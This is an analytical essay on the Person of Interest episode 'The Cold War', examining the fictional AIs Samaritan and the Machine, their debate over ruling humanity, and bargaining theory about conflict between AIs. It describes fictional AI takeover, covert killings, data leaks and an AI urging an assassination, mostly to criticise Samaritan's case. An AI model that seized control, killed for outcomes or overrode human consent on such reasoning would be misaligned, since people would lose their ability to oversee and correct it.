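# Two Rival AIs Argue over Governing Humanity in Person of Interest's "The Cold War"

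## The episode and the story behind it

"The Cold War" is the tenth episode of the fourth season of *Person of Interest*, an American science fiction crime drama created by Jonathan Nolan, which ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. Two artificial superintelligences, the Machine and Samaritan, have been enemies for half a season without speaking to each other. In this episode they meet, each speaking through a human, and argue over whether humans should be governed.

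Amanda Segel wrote the episode and Michael Offer directed it. Offer was new to the series, as Amy Acker, one of its stars, told Roffman in *PERSON OF INTEREST* (2014). CBS showed the episode at 10 p.m. on 16 December 2014 to about 8.94 million viewers, slightly fewer than the previous episode's 9.04 million. People who recorded it and watched within a week brought the total to 12.99 million. It is the first of three linked episodes, and the story breaks off mid-crisis. Viewers waited three weeks for "If-Then-Else" and another week for "Control-Alt-Delete".

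### The Machine and the people around it

In the story, Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, built the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It analyzes electronic communications and surveillance camera footage to identify people who are about to be involved in deadly violence. Finch later testifies that the Machine had stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved some 4,000 lives by the time he handed it over, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*.

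The Machine gives out only a Social Security number, and whoever receives it has to find out whether the person is the likely victim or the likely killer. Finch chose this limit, which keeps the people who use the Machine from browsing everybody's private life and leaves the decision about what to do with a human who has investigated. Finch also distrusts what an AI might do if people followed its orders. Early in "The Cold War", according to The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest*, he argues that such a system obeys human commands without following human logic. Even the supposedly benevolent Machine once told his own team to kill a congressman, and according to Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night's Person Of Interest*, he warns that the next step is killing a great many people for the good of the majority.

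The government wanted to hear only about terrorism. The Machine also predicts ordinary murders, but officials ignored the people involved, the "irrelevant numbers". Finch ignored them too for a while. TV Tropes quotes him as saying, "People die; they've been doing it for a long, long time." His partner Nathan Ingram answered that everyone is relevant to someone, according to a recap on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Person of Interest* (2024). After Ingram died in a bombing that the government had arranged, Finch changed his mind and started rescuing the irrelevant numbers with hired help.

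These are the people a newcomer needs to know:

- Harold Finch (Michael Emerson) built the Machine and leads the team that acts on its irrelevant numbers.
- John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former Special Forces soldier and CIA operative, does much of the rescuing.
- Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) used to kill terrorism suspects for the government, without knowing that a machine had picked them out.
- Root (Amy Acker) is a hacker to whom the Machine speaks directly, and she serves as its avatar, the human who speaks its words to others.
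- John Greer (John Nolan), a former British spy, runs Decima Technologies, the private intelligence firm behind Samaritan.
- Jeremy Lambert (Julian Ovenden) is Greer's right-hand man and does his fieldwork.
- Gabriel Hayward (Oakes Fegley) is a young boy, and Samaritan's avatar.

Greer's side also has an assassin, Martine Rousseau (Cara Buono). A table in Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War* pairs Finch with Greer, Reese with Lambert, Shaw with Martine, and Root with Gabriel. The episode plays on these parallels by having Lambert turn up his coat collar and talk to a street camera, as Reese often does, and by showing Martine cleaning her guns, as Shaw does.

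### How Samaritan came online

Samaritan's original creator was Arthur Claypool, a National Security Agency programmer whose mind was failing by the time the series introduced him. Greer later took over the AI. One viewer in a MetaFilter thread on the episode, *Person of Interest* (2014), pointed out that, as a result, Samaritan never had a mentor, whereas the Machine had Finch.

Samaritan needed the government's surveillance feeds to see anything, but the government already had a working system, so Greer created a reason to replace it. He had secretly set up Vigilance, a violent group opposed to state surveillance, whose members believed in their cause and didn't know who was directing them. When the last episode of season 3 opens, New York is blacked out and Vigilance has already kidnapped Finch and several officials. The group puts them on trial, and its leader believes he is broadcasting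 to the whole world, but only one person is watching. Decima's bomb then destroys the courthouse, Vigilance gets the blame, and a frightened senator lets Greer switch Samaritan on.

The Machine saw the danger and wanted Congressman Roger McCourt dead. His death might have derailed Decima's plans, but the team refused to kill him, and Root says afterwards that this ended any chance of stopping Samaritan. She and Shaw instead slipped seven altered servers into Samaritan's data center. The servers force it to overlook seven false identities, one each for Root, Finch, Reese, Shaw and three allied hackers. "You're not a free man anymore, Harold. You're just a number," Root tells Finch as he abandons his old headquarters.

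When Samaritan comes online, it asks Greer for his commands. He replies, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?", giving up control of the AI he had schemed to switch on. Samaritan can now set its own goals and direct Decima's people toward them, as the Person of Interest Wiki explains, and no human has the authority to approve or refuse its decisions.

Season 4 therefore opens with its heroes in hiding. Reese works as a police detective, Shaw works as a department store salesperson, and the team's base is an abandoned subway station. The Machine is also hiding and has all but stopped talking to Root to avoid giving itself away. Samaritan cannot match the team to their old names, but its human agents can still recognize them by sight. In the two episodes before "The Cold War", Martine recognizes Shaw and nearly kills her. When "The Cold War" begins, Shaw's friends are keeping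 her in the subway station, at first in handcuffs, because she will not stay there willingly.

### Two days in New York

The plot starts with what looks like a routine case. The Machine sends the number of Rachel Farrow, whose husband, a hedge fund manager, abuses her. Reese works out that she plans to kill her husband. When he reaches her, Lambert is already there, talking her out of it. She doesn't need to do it because Lambert has poisoned her husband with an insulin overdose that will pass for an accident. On his way out, Lambert says to the nearest camera, "Samaritan says hello."

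Farrow does not become a murderer, and her husband will not hurt her again. Finch's team would have wanted both results, but Samaritan achieves them by carrying out the killing Farrow was planning, and does it more competently. Reese had a similar case in the first season and a personal reason to be merciless, because an abusive husband had killed the woman he loved. Even so, he sent the man to a Mexican prison and let him live, according to Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2014).

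All over the city, Samaritan's people arrive before the team does. Trains run on time, traffic moves, and the police arrest criminals who had evaded them for years. For a day there is almost no crime in New York. Samaritan had shown no interest in irrelevant numbers before, and the team works out that it is handling them now to draw the Machine into the open. Root corners Lambert in an alley, where he confirms this and says that Samaritan wants to talk.

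The day is impressive, but a number of people die. Mark Oshiro points out in *Mark Watches 'Person of Interest'* that Samaritan executes people no court has convicted and disguises the killings so that nobody will ask about them.

The Machine declines the invitation. Lambert tells Root that the city will now see life "through a less charitable looking glass", and the second day is the reverse of the first. Samaritan publishes New Yorkers' private information, including a list of people in witness protection, and seven of them die. Traffic is gridlocked and drug dealers operate freely. When Finch's team tries to help somebody, Samaritan interferes.

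Samaritan's demonstration shows New York under its protection and under its attack, but not left alone, which is the alternative the Machine stands for. The attack is worse than an ordinary day, although TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* jokes that the chaos is the city's "business as usual". On an ordinary day, nobody gives the witness list to the people the witnesses are hiding from, and Finch's team saves at least some of its numbers.

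The pressure still works, and the Machine agrees to talk, but the human agents first have to settle where. Root sits beside Lambert in a church pew and holds a gun on him. Martine takes the pew behind and puts a pistol to the back of Root's head. Reese then appears in the balcony with a much larger weapon trained on Martine. Nobody shoots, because neither side could do so without losing someone. Lambert, who seems to be enjoying himself, hands over an address.

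It belongs to an elementary school in New Rochelle, just north of the city, where Root finds Gabriel waiting for her. The two AIs argue through them about what humans need, Samaritan announces that it will destroy the Machine, and they part without an agreement.

At the subway station, Shaw is tired of waiting while her friends are in danger and slips out to help them, even though Samaritan can now track her. The Machine sends Root a warning that points to Wall Street but gives no exact address. By then Greer is watching Samaritan break into the New York Stock Exchange's systems and plant a virus that will crash the market. "It has begun," Samaritan tells him. Over the episode, Samaritan's reach steadily expands from one unhappy marriage to a whole city and then to the economy, and The A.V. Club admired this expansion more than anything else in the episode.

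### London, 1973

The title refers literally to the real Cold War, which the episode keeps cutting away to, and more broadly to any conflict in which the parties threaten each other but hold back from open battle. On a science fiction forum, Dave, in *4.10*, suggested that "Phoney War", after the quiet opening months of the Second World War, would have been closer, since there is so little action or even threat at the start. The original title seems the better fit, because cold wars kill people, mostly people who belong to neither side, and that describes the seven witnesses well enough.

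In the 1973 scenes, a young Greer (Emrhys Cooper) works for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. His deputy chief, Blackwood, sends him to kill Oleg Luski, a Soviet KGB agent living in London. Greer and his partner Joshua chase Luski through the streets at night. Greer shoots and wounds him, but Luski kills Joshua. Under questioning, Luski tells Greer that he has been working for MI6 all along and that Blackwood is the real KGB agent. Blackwood had ordered Luski's death to keep him from revealing this.

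Greer lets Luski live. He confronts Blackwood in his office and tells him that one day the "invisible lines" between countries will disappear, and the wars between nations with them. Greer then shoots him, takes his own personnel file and burns it. "Why should a man lose his life for something illusory?" Greer asks. Joshua had died for his country on the orders of Blackwood, who was working for the other side.

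The story is meant to explain why Greer, now an old man, asks a computer for its commands. He concludes that national loyalties are a fiction and that anyone can be bought, so he distrusts every human government, including his own. An AI has no country and can't be bribed. Nerdophiles compares him with Root, who also lost someone close to her when she was young and turned to an AI because people had failed her. Root then met Finch, who gave her a reason to think better of people, but Greer never met anyone like him.

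Gizmodo thought the flashbacks mostly repeated what viewers already knew about Greer. Oshiro doubted that Greer acts on principle, and thought he wants control and sees Samaritan as the best means of getting it. That is hard to reconcile with the scene in which Greer hands control away. Greer's own reasoning has a more serious weakness. Blackwood's treachery is a good reason to distrust the people who run intelligence services, but it is no reason to trust Samaritan, which has just had seven strangers killed to make a point even though nobody bribed it. Greer does not seem to notice this gap when he says, "Harold Finch's machine must learn mankind requires oversight, not coddling."

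## The argument over whether humans should be governed

At the school in New Rochelle, Samaritan explains why it agrees with Greer that mankind needs oversight. It speaks through Gabriel, whom Person of Interest Wiki's *Gabriel Hayward* describes as a ten-year-old who taught himself programming and hacked the Department of Defense. The Machine answers through Root.

### Samaritan's case

Put in order, Samaritan's case has three premises and a conclusion:

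1. Humans left alone destroy themselves. "Human beings need structure, lest they wind up destroying themselves," Samaritan tells the Machine.
2. Free will and religion give humans excuses for war. Wars have burned for thousands of years, it says, because people "relied so ardently on their so-called beliefs".
3. An AI knows more than humans and acts better. Samaritan's way of putting this is "For I am a god."
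4. Therefore an AI should rule. From now on, people "will only need to believe in one thing: me".

The line about structure comes from Person of Interest Wiki, while Doux Reviews and TVLine report the speech about wars and belief. TVLine interprets the beliefs as religious. Greer, whose partner died for his country, would presumably add patriotism. According to Gizmodo, Samaritan also dismisses free will as an excuse for ideology, and therefore for killing.

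The A.V. Club reduces the argument further: AI is more powerful than humans, humans are chaotic, so AI should take control. This shorter version makes it easier to see that the argument lacks a reason why the more powerful party should be in charge. Greer had tried to supply one in season 3, when he told Finch that an AI would make the best leader because it would decide by pure logic, free of human inclinations and inhibitions.

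Samaritan doesn't want to exterminate humanity, but its reasons are practical rather than affectionate. It tells the Machine that both AIs feed on information, that humans produce this information, and that neither AI would have a purpose without people.

Samaritan's need for data from people protects them less than it seems to. It gives Samaritan a use for a large population that keeps making phone calls and walking past cameras, but no reason to care about any particular person, and frightened people produce data too. A viewer on the DVD Talk forum, in *Person of Interest (S4E10)* (2014), suggested that if Samaritan depends on people for data, it is vulnerable as well, because the heroes could cut off its inputs and leave it "blind, deaf and dumb".

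### The Machine's reply

"I was built with something you were not," the Machine answers. "A moral code." It says that an AI without one doesn't deserve to be in this world, and that the world and its choices belong to humans. When Samaritan talks of being a god, the Machine replies, "I have come to learn there is little difference between gods and monsters."

The moral code is the Machine's name for the limits Finch gave it. TV Tropes' *Death Benefit* describes the central limit as the belief that every human life has value and nobody should be sacrificed for the greater good. Finch taught this over time. In Nerdophiles' reading, he knew he couldn't build a perfect machine, so he tried to build one that could learn to understand humans. Samaritan, by contrast, still sees the world in black and white, as a small child does.

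The remark about gods and monsters is the best thing the Machine says. Root has been calling it a god for a couple of seasons, and here it rejects the title. It seems to mean that anything powerful enough to run the world is dangerous whatever its intentions, because nobody can question it or make it stop. That argument works even if the Machine is no better than Samaritan.

It is hard to reconcile with the appeal to a moral code, though. If the code makes the Machine better than Samaritan, a god with a code should be very different from a monster, and people might reasonably want such a god to rule them. The Machine can hold both views only if its code includes a refusal to rule.

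### The congressman

Samaritan then attacks the code. It says that it has seen the code waver, and that Finch could not stop the Machine from evolving because the Machine isn't like humans. It also recalls that as soon as it became aware, it learned that the Machine had tried to kill it. The wavering refers to the Machine's attempt to have Congressman McCourt killed in "Death Benefit", an episode from eight months earlier.

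McCourt heads the House Rules Committee and can speed a bill through or block it. When the Machine sends Finch and Reese his number, they assume that somebody wants him dead. But the armed Decima men following McCourt are guarding him, as MetaFilter's recap explains. He has been fast-tracking the surveillance law that Samaritan needs, and Decima has been rewarding him with insider stock tips. Reese then realizes that McCourt is the victim and that the people threatening his life are "us", meaning Reese's own team.

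Finch admits that the Machine might do this if one death would save a great many people. He tries to talk McCourt out of the deal, then to bribe him. McCourt refuses the money because he thinks the law is good for the country. "The people want to be protected, they just don't want to know how," he says, repeating a line Finch used in the first episode.

Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* recounts the team's argument that follows. Reese asks whether they would be "sacrificing the life of one to save the lives of many". Shaw says that six months ago she would have shot McCourt already, but that she has since "kind of gotten used to saving people". She thinks they should trust the Machine about McCourt because they have only saved anyone by trusting it. Finch answers that if the Machine is "asking us to commit murder", then "that's a place I can't go". Reese takes his gun into the room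 where McCourt is sitting but leaves him alive, and McCourt goes straight back to promoting the law.

The wiki compares the choice to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which you can divert a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Unlike the one person on the side track, McCourt is helping to cause the danger. But the five people in the thought experiment will certainly die if the train isn't diverted, whereas Finch's team has only a prediction, and Reese had to guess at that from a number the Machine sent. Murder wasn't obviously the only option, either. Finch had evidence of insider trading and threatened to report it, but nothing came of the threat.

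Events bear the Machine out all the same. Dozens of innocent people died because the team held back, as Doux Reviews notes.

The Machine wavered, to a point, on the rule that nobody may be sacrificed for the greater good when it proposed killing a man over non-violent acts. The Doux Reviews critic, who had come to trust the Machine completely, was shocked. But TV Tropes points out that it could have sent Root, who follows its orders blindly, and instead left the decision to Finch, who had once said he wanted a human element in its decisions. When the answer was no, the Machine took no action of its own, whereas Samaritan kills without asking anyone.

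### Finch and Shaw

Finch and Shaw have a similar argument in the subway station. When Finch brings up McCourt as a warning about benevolent AIs, Shaw reminds him that she used to kill plenty of people on the Machine's information, and that he built it for that purpose.

History supports her argument, and Reese had made the same point in the argument about McCourt when he asked, "What do you think happened when it gave the government a terrorist number?" Finch's safeguard is that a human always makes the final decision, so it is only as good as the humans who decide. It was working as he designed it during the years when Shaw was shooting people.

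Finch can reply that at least somebody could have refused. Doux Reviews explains that Samaritan's peaceful New York troubles him because a non-human would be solely responsible for judging and sentencing everyone in the world. His objection doesn't depend on sympathy for Rachel Farrow's husband, whom few people will mourn. The rest of the team accepts that bad things will sometimes happen if people have free will, although Shaw is somewhat undecided.

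Gizmodo raises the possibility that human morality means nothing to a mind that takes in as much information as these two AIs do. If that's true, it undermines both AIs' arguments, and Finch's training only delayed the problem.

### Hobbes and the need for a ruler

Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651 after years of civil war, made a far better case that humans need structure. He argued that people are roughly equal, in the sense that even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. Without "a common power to keep them all in awe", even people who are neither stupid nor fanatical have a reason to strike first, if only out of fear that somebody else will. Nobody farms or builds, because others could take whatever they made, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes's solution was for everyone to hand the right to govern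 themselves to a sovereign, and he thought almost any sovereign was better than none.

A viewer in the MetaFilter thread on "The Cold War" wished Samaritan had made a pitch close to this one, pointing to how terribly people treat each other and asking for help to fix it. The viewer thought that pitch, with the threat left unsaid, would have been more convincing and scarier.

Even so, Hobbes's argument doesn't fully support Samaritan's case for ruling. He told people to set up a government if they had none and to obey it if they had one. New York already has a common power, with courts and a police force, so by his standards Samaritan is a rebel.

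Samaritan's argument is stronger when applied to wars between countries, since no higher power restrains them. Hobbes wrote that kings face each other in the "posture of gladiators". He didn't conclude that kings needed a ruler, because each king still protects his subjects' work, which spares them the misery of living without government. Nuclear weapons make that less reassuring than it was in 1651. Samaritan could have pointed this out, especially in an episode called "The Cold War", but it cites thousands of years of war instead. Humanity survived those wars, so they are weaker evidence that it will destroy itself.

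Samaritan's explanation of war creates another difficulty for its plan. If people fight because they believe things too strongly, asking everyone to believe in Samaritan does not remove the cause. The plan works only if nobody dissents, and Finch's team already does.

### New York as evidence

Samaritan's other evidence is the two-day demonstration. Oshiro objects that the crime-free day can't justify Samaritan, because only Samaritan's thousands of interventions made it crime-free, and treating it as proof begs the question. That objection seems too strong, since a vaccination campaign also produces its own results, and they still count in its favor.

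One day without crime shows little about how Samaritan would govern, especially since Samaritan chose the day and staged it as bait. The executions also count against it. Oshiro is more persuasive when he asks where they would end, and whether Samaritan would start eliminating entire groups. He adds that some victims might have preferred to confront the people who hurt them, but never got the chance. A reader of Doux Reviews noticed that since Samaritan took over, the show's opening credits have labeled more and more people "deviant", without explaining what the label means or what happens to them. The day shows that Samaritan has the power to stop crime, but whether it would rule well depends on things like that label, which New Yorkers have no way of asking about.

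The day of disorder gives the claim about human nature some support. Samaritan published the list of protected witnesses, but presumably people killed them, and The A.V. Club thinks the leaks demonstrated people's capacity for evil as well as Samaritan's wrath. Still, witness protection is a human institution, and it had been keeping those seven people alive. Because Samaritan removed a protection that humans had built to prevent such killings, the deaths are poor evidence of what humans do when left alone.

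Hobbes gives New Yorkers another reason not to be impressed. In *Leviathan*, he argues that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. He had in mind rulers who lose that power. A ruler that has it, and uses it to tell murderers where their targets live, seems to have an even weaker claim to obedience.

### Knowing more and having the right to rule

Within the story, Samaritan clearly knows more than any human, but it doesn't know everything. It sits across a table from Root and can't identify her, which it blames on a hardware problem, as one viewer recalled in the forum thread Dave started. The altered servers still keep it from recognizing her.

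Whether Samaritan also acts better depends on what "better" means. It dealt with Farrow's husband more efficiently than Reese would have, but efficiency is about how to reach a goal, and Greer's "pure logic" can't supply the goal. Logic can find the quickest way to rid the streets of crime, but it can't determine how many people it would be right to kill in the process.

If Samaritan did have better goals than most people, that alone wouldn't give it the right to rule them. A surgeon who knows far more than you do about your heart still needs your consent to operate on it. Even Hobbes, who defended absolute rule, rejected Aristotle's view that wiser people are by nature fit to command. He argued that people become masters and servants by consent, not by "difference of wit".

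Nobody has consented to Samaritan. Most New Yorkers don't know it exists, and even the senator who let Greer switch it on thought he was getting the system Greer had promised him, one that "not only listens but obeys".

Hobbes did, however, write that someone with irresistible power would have dominion over everyone by nature, and that this is why God has the right to rule. "For I am a god" is therefore the one line in Samaritan's speech that could support its conclusion, if it were true. But Samaritan does not have irresistible power. It depends on humans for its data, and four people are resisting it from a subway station.

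The Machine never explains why free will matters so much, but John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) does. Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". One reason is that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do. Mill's deeper reason is that people develop judgment by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them, so someone whose life is planned by others may be safe but never grow up.

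Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argued against the old idea that a perfect despot would be the best ruler. He pointed out that such a despot would have to be "all-seeing", and that no king has enough time for that. Samaritan solves that problem. But Mill objected even to a despot who could manage it, because the result would be a superhuman mind "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". That objection applies to Samaritan even if every day is like the first one.

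Mill's argument gives less reason to object to the crime-fighting, because stopping a murder prevents harm to others. He accepted that governments may act before a crime takes place, but warned that prevention is easier to abuse than punishment, since almost anything people are free to do could make some crime easier. He also made an exception that suits Samaritan, because he thought liberty was not for children or for peoples he called barbarians, whom a despot could legitimately rule in order to improve them.

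Samaritan in effect extends that exception to the whole species, although Mill's exception expires once people can improve through free discussion. In season 5, Gabriel tells Shaw that human society has reached a bottleneck and that Samaritan can help. When she isn't convinced after a brief discussion, he presses a button and blows up a building, although the scene turns out to be a simulation.

### The Machine's secrecy

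The Machine also watches everybody without asking. When it sends Finch a number, strangers with false names enter somebody's life and change its course. No voter approved this, so the Machine's defense of free will may be hypocritical.

The Machine can intervene and still respect free will, if free will means living your own life without someone killing you. It acts to prevent violence and otherwise lets people make their own choices, good and bad. Mill would accept that aim, though he would worry about the surveillance. If Reese had reached Farrow before Lambert did, she would still have had to decide what to do about her marriage, but Lambert made that decision for her.

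The defense is much weaker if free will includes a say in who governs you and how. The choice about McCourt affected the whole country, but it depended on what Finch could bring himself to do. He made that choice in secret, about a secret system, and he agrees with McCourt that people would rather not know how others protect them. The Machine tells Samaritan that the world belongs to humans, but in practice a handful of people decide what to do with its predictions, and the Machine chose most of those people.

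Near the end of the series, according to TV Tropes' *Season 5, Episode 11*, the Machine itself complains that it can stop a few murders but not the self-destructive cycles that lead to them, and that it can't bring about real change while its restraints remain. Samaritan had told it much the same thing in New Rochelle.

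## The meeting as a negotiation, and why it fails

Both AIs speak through people in New Rochelle. Root sits at a school desk opposite Gabriel, and throughout the scene "I" refers to the Machine when she speaks and to Samaritan when he does.

### The two avatars

In computing, an avatar is usually a picture that stands for a human user. Person of Interest Wiki points out that in this episode, humans stand for computers instead. The word's older Hindu meaning, a god who has come to earth in bodily form, fits better. Gabriel shares his name with the angel who brought Mary God's message.

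Root chose to speak for the Machine. She is an adult who went looking for it long before it spoke to her, and kidnapped Finch to get to it. Gabriel is a child whom Samaritan picked over Greer to speak for it. One viewer in the MetaFilter thread thought Samaritan exploits the boy in a way the Machine has never exploited Root. That seems right, although Root's freedom has limits too. She has decided to obey the Machine, so she goes alone to meet an enemy whose assassin has just held a pistol to her head.

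The Machine is hiding, and a direct connection might lead Samaritan to it, so it speaks through Root, who can deliver its words without revealing its location. This is slower than a network, over which the two AIs could presumably exchange the same arguments in a fraction of a second. After the standoff in the church, Samaritan sends Gabriel because nobody on Finch's side would shoot him. It can rely on that only because Finch's side has the scruples Samaritan looks down on.

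The audience probably gains the most from the meeting. Another MetaFilter viewer noted that the two AIs had never spoken to viewers so directly. Gizmodo's reviewer winced at the old device of a godlike being speaking through a small child, while Oshiro called the choice bold and bizarre and expected it to haunt him forever.

The Machine had first spoken through Root a season earlier, in "Aletheia". In that episode Control, the intelligence chief who runs the government's secret counterterrorism program, is hunting for Samaritan, which is then only Arthur Claypool's abandoned project. According to MetaFilter's recap, she holds Finch, Shaw and Claypool at gunpoint to find it. She later captures and tortures Root, but Root overpowers her and speaks to her on the Machine's behalf.

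Jonathan Nolan, the series' creator, discussed that scene in Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*. He compared the Machine to the CIA, which in 1959 had one group planning to assassinate Fidel Castro and another down the hallway courting him. The Machine has a different relationship with each person it deals with, so Control was hearing Root's version of the Machine. Nolan didn't think this made Root's words any less genuine. But the group courting Castro could hardly have vouched for the group trying to kill him, and a promise from the Machine is harder to trust for the same reason.

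### What each side wants

Person of Interest Wiki calls the meeting a negotiation, but there isn't much in it to negotiate over.

| | Samaritan | The Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | To rule, and to study the Machine before destroying it | To survive, and to leave the world to humans |
| Offers | The lives of the Machine's human agents | Nothing |
| Threatens | To destroy the Machine, and its agents with it | Nothing |

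Samaritan asks the Machine whether it knows it can't win, and the Machine says yes. The Machine asks whether it has come to meet its destroyer. Samaritan replies, as TVLine reports, "I wanted to see inside the mind of a fallen god", so that it can avoid the same mistakes. An interview could serve that purpose even if the two never agreed on anything.

Samaritan comes closest to making an offer when it asks the Machine, "Will you give your life to save your human agents?" A MetaFilter viewer summed up the terms as the survival of a handful of people, offered by the side that holds all the power. The Machine answers that its people share its belief that the world belongs to humans, and Samaritan replies, "So be it." Gizmodo calls the result an impasse because Samaritan wants to destroy the Machine, which doesn't want to be destroyed.

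Root is in the room, but Finch, Reese and Shaw never hear the offer. The Machine is probably right about what they would say, and Shaw is about to risk her life without anyone asking her to. Still, just after arguing that humans should make their own choices, the Machine turns down a chance to save the team's lives without consulting most of them.

### Why fight at all?

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever settlement it ends in. Even if one side expected to gain from fighting, an explanation of the war still has to show why the two couldn't find a deal that was better for both.

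Suppose control of the world is worth 100 to each AI. Samaritan would win a fight with probability 0.9, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 5.

- For Samaritan, fighting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85.
- For the Machine, fighting is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5.

The two figures add up to 90 because fighting would waste the other 10. Any split that gives Samaritan between 85 and 95 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. If they settle on 90 and 10, each gets 5 more than it would expect from fighting. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. If *p* is the stronger side's chance of winning, the range runs from *p* minus its own costs of fighting to *p* plus its opponent's costs. The width of the range depends only on those costs, and changing *p* moves the range up or down.

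This makes the Machine's "yes" puzzling, because a weaker side has reason to accept a small share. If Samaritan were certain to win, the Machine would lose 5 by fighting, so it should prefer even a share of zero to a fight.

A lopsided deal is also easy to imagine, because the season began with something close to one. Samaritan had the government's feeds and the Machine had the irrelevant numbers, and the two could have agreed to keep that division.

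Fearon's model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling with everything it has and that both lose something by fighting. The second assumption is doubtful for Samaritan, since New Yorkers suffer most of the harm from what it does. But even if Samaritan lost nothing by fighting, it would gain from any share above 90, and the Machine would still accept any deal that left it more than 5.

### Hidden strengths

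One of Fearon's explanations is that each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. In the example above, if both sides were sure of winning, each would value fighting at 95, and no split of the 100 could satisfy both.

Telling the truth may not help. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia was almost certain it could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made its plan less likely to work by explaining it.

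The Machine has the same problem. Its best protection is the altered servers in Samaritan's data center, but it can't mention them to impress Samaritan without revealing what to remove. It also hides well. Later in the season, Samaritan has an antivirus company search the world for traces of the Machine's code and finds nothing, according to Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest Shows What Happens When You Look A God In The Eye*.

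Even so, hidden strength explains little about this meeting. The two AIs agree about who is stronger, and Samaritan has just spent two days proving its power in a way a weaker system couldn't have faked. But Samaritan doesn't know how determined the Machine is, so it asks and gets a clear answer.

Fearon notes that a small country may fight a war it expects to lose in order to earn a reputation for being hard to conquer, and gives Finland and Chechnya as examples. This reason doesn't apply to the Machine either, because a reputation is useful against later enemies, and the Machine has only one enemy, which intends to destroy it completely.

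### Promises nobody can enforce

Fearon's other main explanation is that the two sides may see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to prevent it. Fear of later retaliation, which often keeps people cooperating, doesn't deter either of them because the victim would be dead.

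The advantage of attacking first can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose Samaritan wins 95 percent of the time if it attacks first, but only 80 percent of the time if the Machine does, and each side loses the equivalent of 5 percent of the stakes by fighting. Samaritan then expects 90 percent from a surprise attack, so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. The Machine expects 15 percent from its own surprise attack, so it will keep the peace only if Samaritan gets at most 85 percent. No split meets both conditions, although both sides would still prefer many splits to a fight without surprise.

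Samaritan's offer has this flaw in an extreme form, because if the Machine dies to save its agents, nobody will be left to make Samaritan spare them. Samaritan had the protected witnesses killed just to get a meeting, and Root, Finch and the others would be far more troublesome to it. The Machine should refuse even if it cares only about keeping those people alive.

Smaller concessions carry a similar risk. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the islands to demand more. This led to a war that both countries had wanted to avoid. If the Machine handed over its servers or its location in exchange for peace, Samaritan could demand more the next day.

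Fearon's account of preventive war also helps explain Samaritan's grudge at the meeting. A power that expects to decline may attack while it still can, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The Machine was in that position when it wanted Congressman McCourt dead. Samaritan couldn't have reassured it with a promise to behave, because nobody had switched Samaritan on yet. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the same concern about states, arguing that problems of trust, even more than hidden information, create a serious risk of war when one country is close to building superintelligence.

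This explanation fits the scene better than Fearon's others. It doesn't require either AI to make a mistake, and it would hold even if the Machine were as selfish as Samaritan.

### One throne

The remaining possibility is that the prize can't be divided. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because the parties can usually trade one issue for another, pay each other off, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The two princes whose rival claims to the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War could in principle have alternated as king, although nobody would have accepted that arrangement.

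Samaritan talks as if power over humanity can't be shared. It wants people to believe in one thing only, and sharing even a little power would make it less convincing as a god. But near the end of the series, when Finch is about to release a computer virus that would destroy both AIs, Greer tells him that Samaritan now wants to rule together with the Machine. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) explains the offer by saying that Samaritan would need an opponent to keep it entertained once it had humanity under control. A simpler explanation is that Samaritan could now lose. Either way, it could have offered to share power earlier, but it didn't while it felt safe.

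The Machine may be the party that can't accept a division of power. It doesn't want a share of the power to rule people, because it thinks no AI should have that power. It could ask Samaritan to leave some people alone, but that would mean accepting Samaritan's rule over everyone else, and Finch taught it not to sacrifice anyone for the greater good. Fearon thought that when an issue looks indivisible, the cause usually lies in the parties' politics or customs, but here it would be the Machine's moral code.

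### When AIs do agree

Being superintelligent may not help the two parties get around these problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of what could go wrong when AI systems deal with each other, argues that bargaining fails because of the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AIs won't necessarily do better. It defines conflict broadly, as any outcome between parties with partly competing goals that could be better for one without being worse for another. The fight worth 85 and 5 qualifies, since a split of 90 and 10 is better for both.

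Two experiments tested language models from 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than current ones. In one, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models they tested escalated in some way, even though peaceful options were available. In the other, Piatti and colleagues had groups of models share resources such as a fishing lake, and even the best groups kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. This is some evidence that AIs can miss a deal that would benefit all of them, though the models in the fishing experiment weren't trying to rule humanity.

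Hammond and colleagues see one way AIs might do better than Fearon's gunslingers. AIs consist of code that other AIs can read, so they might be able to prove what they intend to do. In New Rochelle, only Samaritan wants to look inside its opponent's mind, and it wants to do so to win. The Machine can't open itself to inspection without helping Samaritan destroy it.

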